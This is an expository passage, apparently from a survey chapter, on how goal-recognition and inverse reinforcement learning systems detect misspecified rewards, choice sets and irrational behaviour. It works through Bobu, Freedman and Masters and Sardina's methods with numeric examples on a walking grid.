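In inverse reinforcement learning, the counterpart of an unlisted goal is a reason for acting that the reward function can't express. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the example of a robot arm that carries a cup past a person. The person pushes the arm away because it is too close. The robot's reward function includes the distance to the table but not the distance to people. The push also happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot learns that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

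Keeping a probability distribution over rewards doesn't help, because Bayesian updating only compares the rewards the robot can represent. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate how well any of those rewards could explain the push. People normally try not to waste effort. If a much smaller push would have produced the same change in the features the robot knows about, the person was probably trying to change something else.

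Let u be the person's push, u\* the smallest push that produces the same change in the known features, and k the number of joints the push acts on. The estimate of β is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Suppose a person pushes an arm with seven joints, and the push u has ‖u‖² = 10. If the smallest sufficient push has ‖u\*‖² = 9, the person pushed efficiently and β̂ is 3.5. If it has ‖u\*‖² = 2, most of the effort was unnecessary and β̂ is 0.44.

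The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned something it knows about, using examples that the team labelled in advance. It updates its reward weights θ by

θ′ = θ − α w (Φ_new − Φ_old),

where Φ_old and Φ_new are the feature totals of the arm's path before and after the push, α is a step size, and w is between 0 and 1. Here θ describes costs, so a feature that the push increased gets a lower weight. The factor w is the probability that the push was relevant, given β̂ and the size of the change. If w is 1, the robot learns as usual, and if w is 0, it learns nothing. The robot still moves when pushed but doesn't treat the push as a lesson.

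Bobu and colleagues first had 12 people push a robot arm to correct a cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. The arm did not learn from these pushes. They then calculated β̂ as if the robot knew only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person meant to correct, and close to 0 when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody intended.

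In a second study, 12 other people corrected a learning robot in four household tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious method produced paths significantly closer to the desired ones than the usual method did. The methods did not differ significantly in the other two tasks. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method. The study was small, and the robot needed labelled examples for each feature to judge which pushes were relevant.

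*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over rewards and values of β. If the behaviour is plausible only at low values of β, whatever the reward, the robot concludes that its set of rewards is too limited. The method builds on earlier work that used the same signal to adjust a robot's confidence in its predictions about pedestrians, each heading for one of a fixed set of places.

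The signal appears on the grid when the recognizer chooses the β that best fits the walker's steps under destination A. This β has no upper limit after the two steps north, then falls to 0.90 after one step west, 0.42 after two, 0.11 after three and 0 after four. After all six steps, the best-fitting β is also 0 for B and C.

Bobu and colleagues point out that a goal missing from the list can look like slight noise in a person's behaviour if some known reward explains that behaviour fairly well. This is more likely when the robot can represent many rewards. In the extreme case, where every action in every state can have its own reward, the result of Cao and colleagues described earlier implies that some reward fits any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability. The fit is then never poor, so checking it can't show that the true goal is missing. With a limited set of rewards,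 more data from varied situations may help, since a wrong reward that explains one demonstration will eventually fail on another.

### Options the actor never had

The recognizer's list of what the actor could have done can also be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because they don't notice the cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

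Suppose the robot considers two equally likely hypotheses, that the shopper prefers value and that the shopper prefers packaging. The preferred pack is worth 1 and the other 0, with β = 1. The robot then gives the flashy pack a likelihood of 0.27 under the first hypothesis and 0.73 under the second. After one trip it is 73% sure that the shopper prefers packaging, and after three trips 95% sure. But the shopper had only one option, so the purchases are no evidence of preference, and the robot should still be at 50%.

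Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four 20 by 20 grids with lava, where the robot learned from the best demonstration available to a simulated person. The true reward was always among the robot's hypotheses, so the robot was wrong only about which options the person had. It tended to become overconfident when it overlooked some of the person's options, and underconfident when it assumed the person had options they didn't have. In every class of error, the median loss in performance was zero, because the robot's best policy often stayed the same.

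The errors were most harmful when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option and also overlooked options the person did have. Some of these cases were ten times worse than the worst cases in related classes of error. In the most extreme ones, the demonstration was the worst of the options the robot considered, judged by the true reward, and the robot learned something close to the opposite of that reward.

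Small errors about which options a person considered can matter as well. In a further test, the best demonstration avoided the lava but didn't end at the square marked as the goal. The simulated person considered only demonstrations that ended there, so they took a long path through lava. The robot assumed they had rejected the lava-free path, so it formed very wrong beliefs about the reward.

Freedman and colleagues note that the robot can easily detect the error if the person does something outside its list, because the robot had treated that choice as impossible. They recommend that it then fall back on a safe default policy. A Boltzmann model on the grid gives every step some probability, so the robot never sees an impossible step. The designer has to choose how low a likelihood must be to count as practically impossible.

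### What else could explain a poor fit?

A poor fit shows that something in the recognizer's assumptions is wrong, but not what. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, give three reasons why behaviour can look irrational. The actor may be deceptive, may really be irrational (drunk, for example), or may have different costs from the ones the recognizer assumes. An unlisted goal is a fourth reason. In their cooking example, the candidate goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, and the cook heats the oven. They call this irrational because it is wasted effort for all three dishes, but most people would guess that the cook is baking something.

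Masters and Sardina also found that the 2010 cost-difference formula can favour one goal more strongly as behaviour gets less efficient. If the cost differences are 0 for one goal and 1 for another, and β = 1, the first goal has a probability of 0.65. If the actor then walks in a circle that adds 4 to both differences, the probability rises to 0.73. This happens because the formula compresses the contrast between goals when the differences are near zero, and the detour moves them away from zero. In their zigzag example, the formula gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and, a few observations later, gave another goal more than 0.99.

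Their remedy begins with a rationality measure. For each goal, it divides the cost of the cheapest plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations, and it takes the highest of these ratios. The measure is 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal, and falls as it becomes wasteful for all of them. Raised to a power that the designer picks, it becomes the β in

P(G | O) ∝ exp(−β Δ(G, O)),

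where Δ is the same cost difference as before. The order of the goals stays the same, but the probabilities become more equal as the actor's behaviour gets worse. At the end of the zigzag, the gap between the most and least likely goals was 0.07, compared with 0.58 under the 2010 formula.

On the grid, the measure is 1 after two steps north. After the four steps west, the ratios are 4/12 for A, 8/16 for B and 4/16 for C, so the measure is 0.5, the largest of the three. Raising it to the power of 2 gives a β of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.42 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.16 for C. If the walker continues west, the probabilities approach a third each.

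Equal probabilities are safer than false confidence, but they look the same as having no evidence. An observer can tell the two apart by checking the rationality measure, which is 1 at the start and about 0.17 after twenty steps west. Masters and Sardina suggest using a low value as a signal for closer surveillance, perhaps by a person.

Inefficient movement may not mean that the true goal is missing from the list. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* cites experiments in which observers often recognized goals quickly and correctly from movements that were far from optimal, and were slower with optimal ones. A recognizer that treated every inefficient movement as a sign of an unlisted goal would therefore reject many goals that people recognize easily.

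What the actor does next can help. The walker on the grid might have any of the four reasons for going west, and each leads to different behaviour later:

| Reason for going west | What would probably follow | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The goal isn't listed | An efficient route to some other place, where the walker stops | The end of the walk |
| The walker is clumsy or lost | Mistakes in several directions, with some backtracking | A longer walk, or earlier walks by the same person |
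| The costs are different, for example because a fence blocks the way north | A turn towards a listed goal, with the same detour on other days | Several complete walks |
| The walker wants to mislead the observer | A late turn towards a listed goal | Walks on which the person didn't expect to be watched |

With complete walks, a recognizer can learn the costs by inverse reinforcement learning and check whether the detour still looks strange under those costs. The evidence in the table often arrives too late for an assistant that has to act while the walker is moving. Until the evidence arrives, the assistant can choose an action that does little harm under any explanation, as Freedman and colleagues recommend for impossible choices.

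It can also ask about the goal, as BALI does, but it needs a suitable trigger. Ghose and colleagues' robot asks when the expected information gain outweighs the penalty for interrupting. On the grid, the expected gain from learning which of A, B and C is right equals the entropy of their probabilities. This falls from 58% of its maximum after the two steps north to 47% after the walker turns west, so a robot with this rule would be less likely to ask just as its list stopped explaining the behaviour. A low likelihood, a low β̂ or a low rationality measure would be a better trigger.

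The question also has to allow answers that are not on the list. If the recognizer asks "Are you going to A or B?", the walker might only reply "no". Asking "Where are you going?" would give the recognizer a new candidate, if the walker is willing to answer truthfully.
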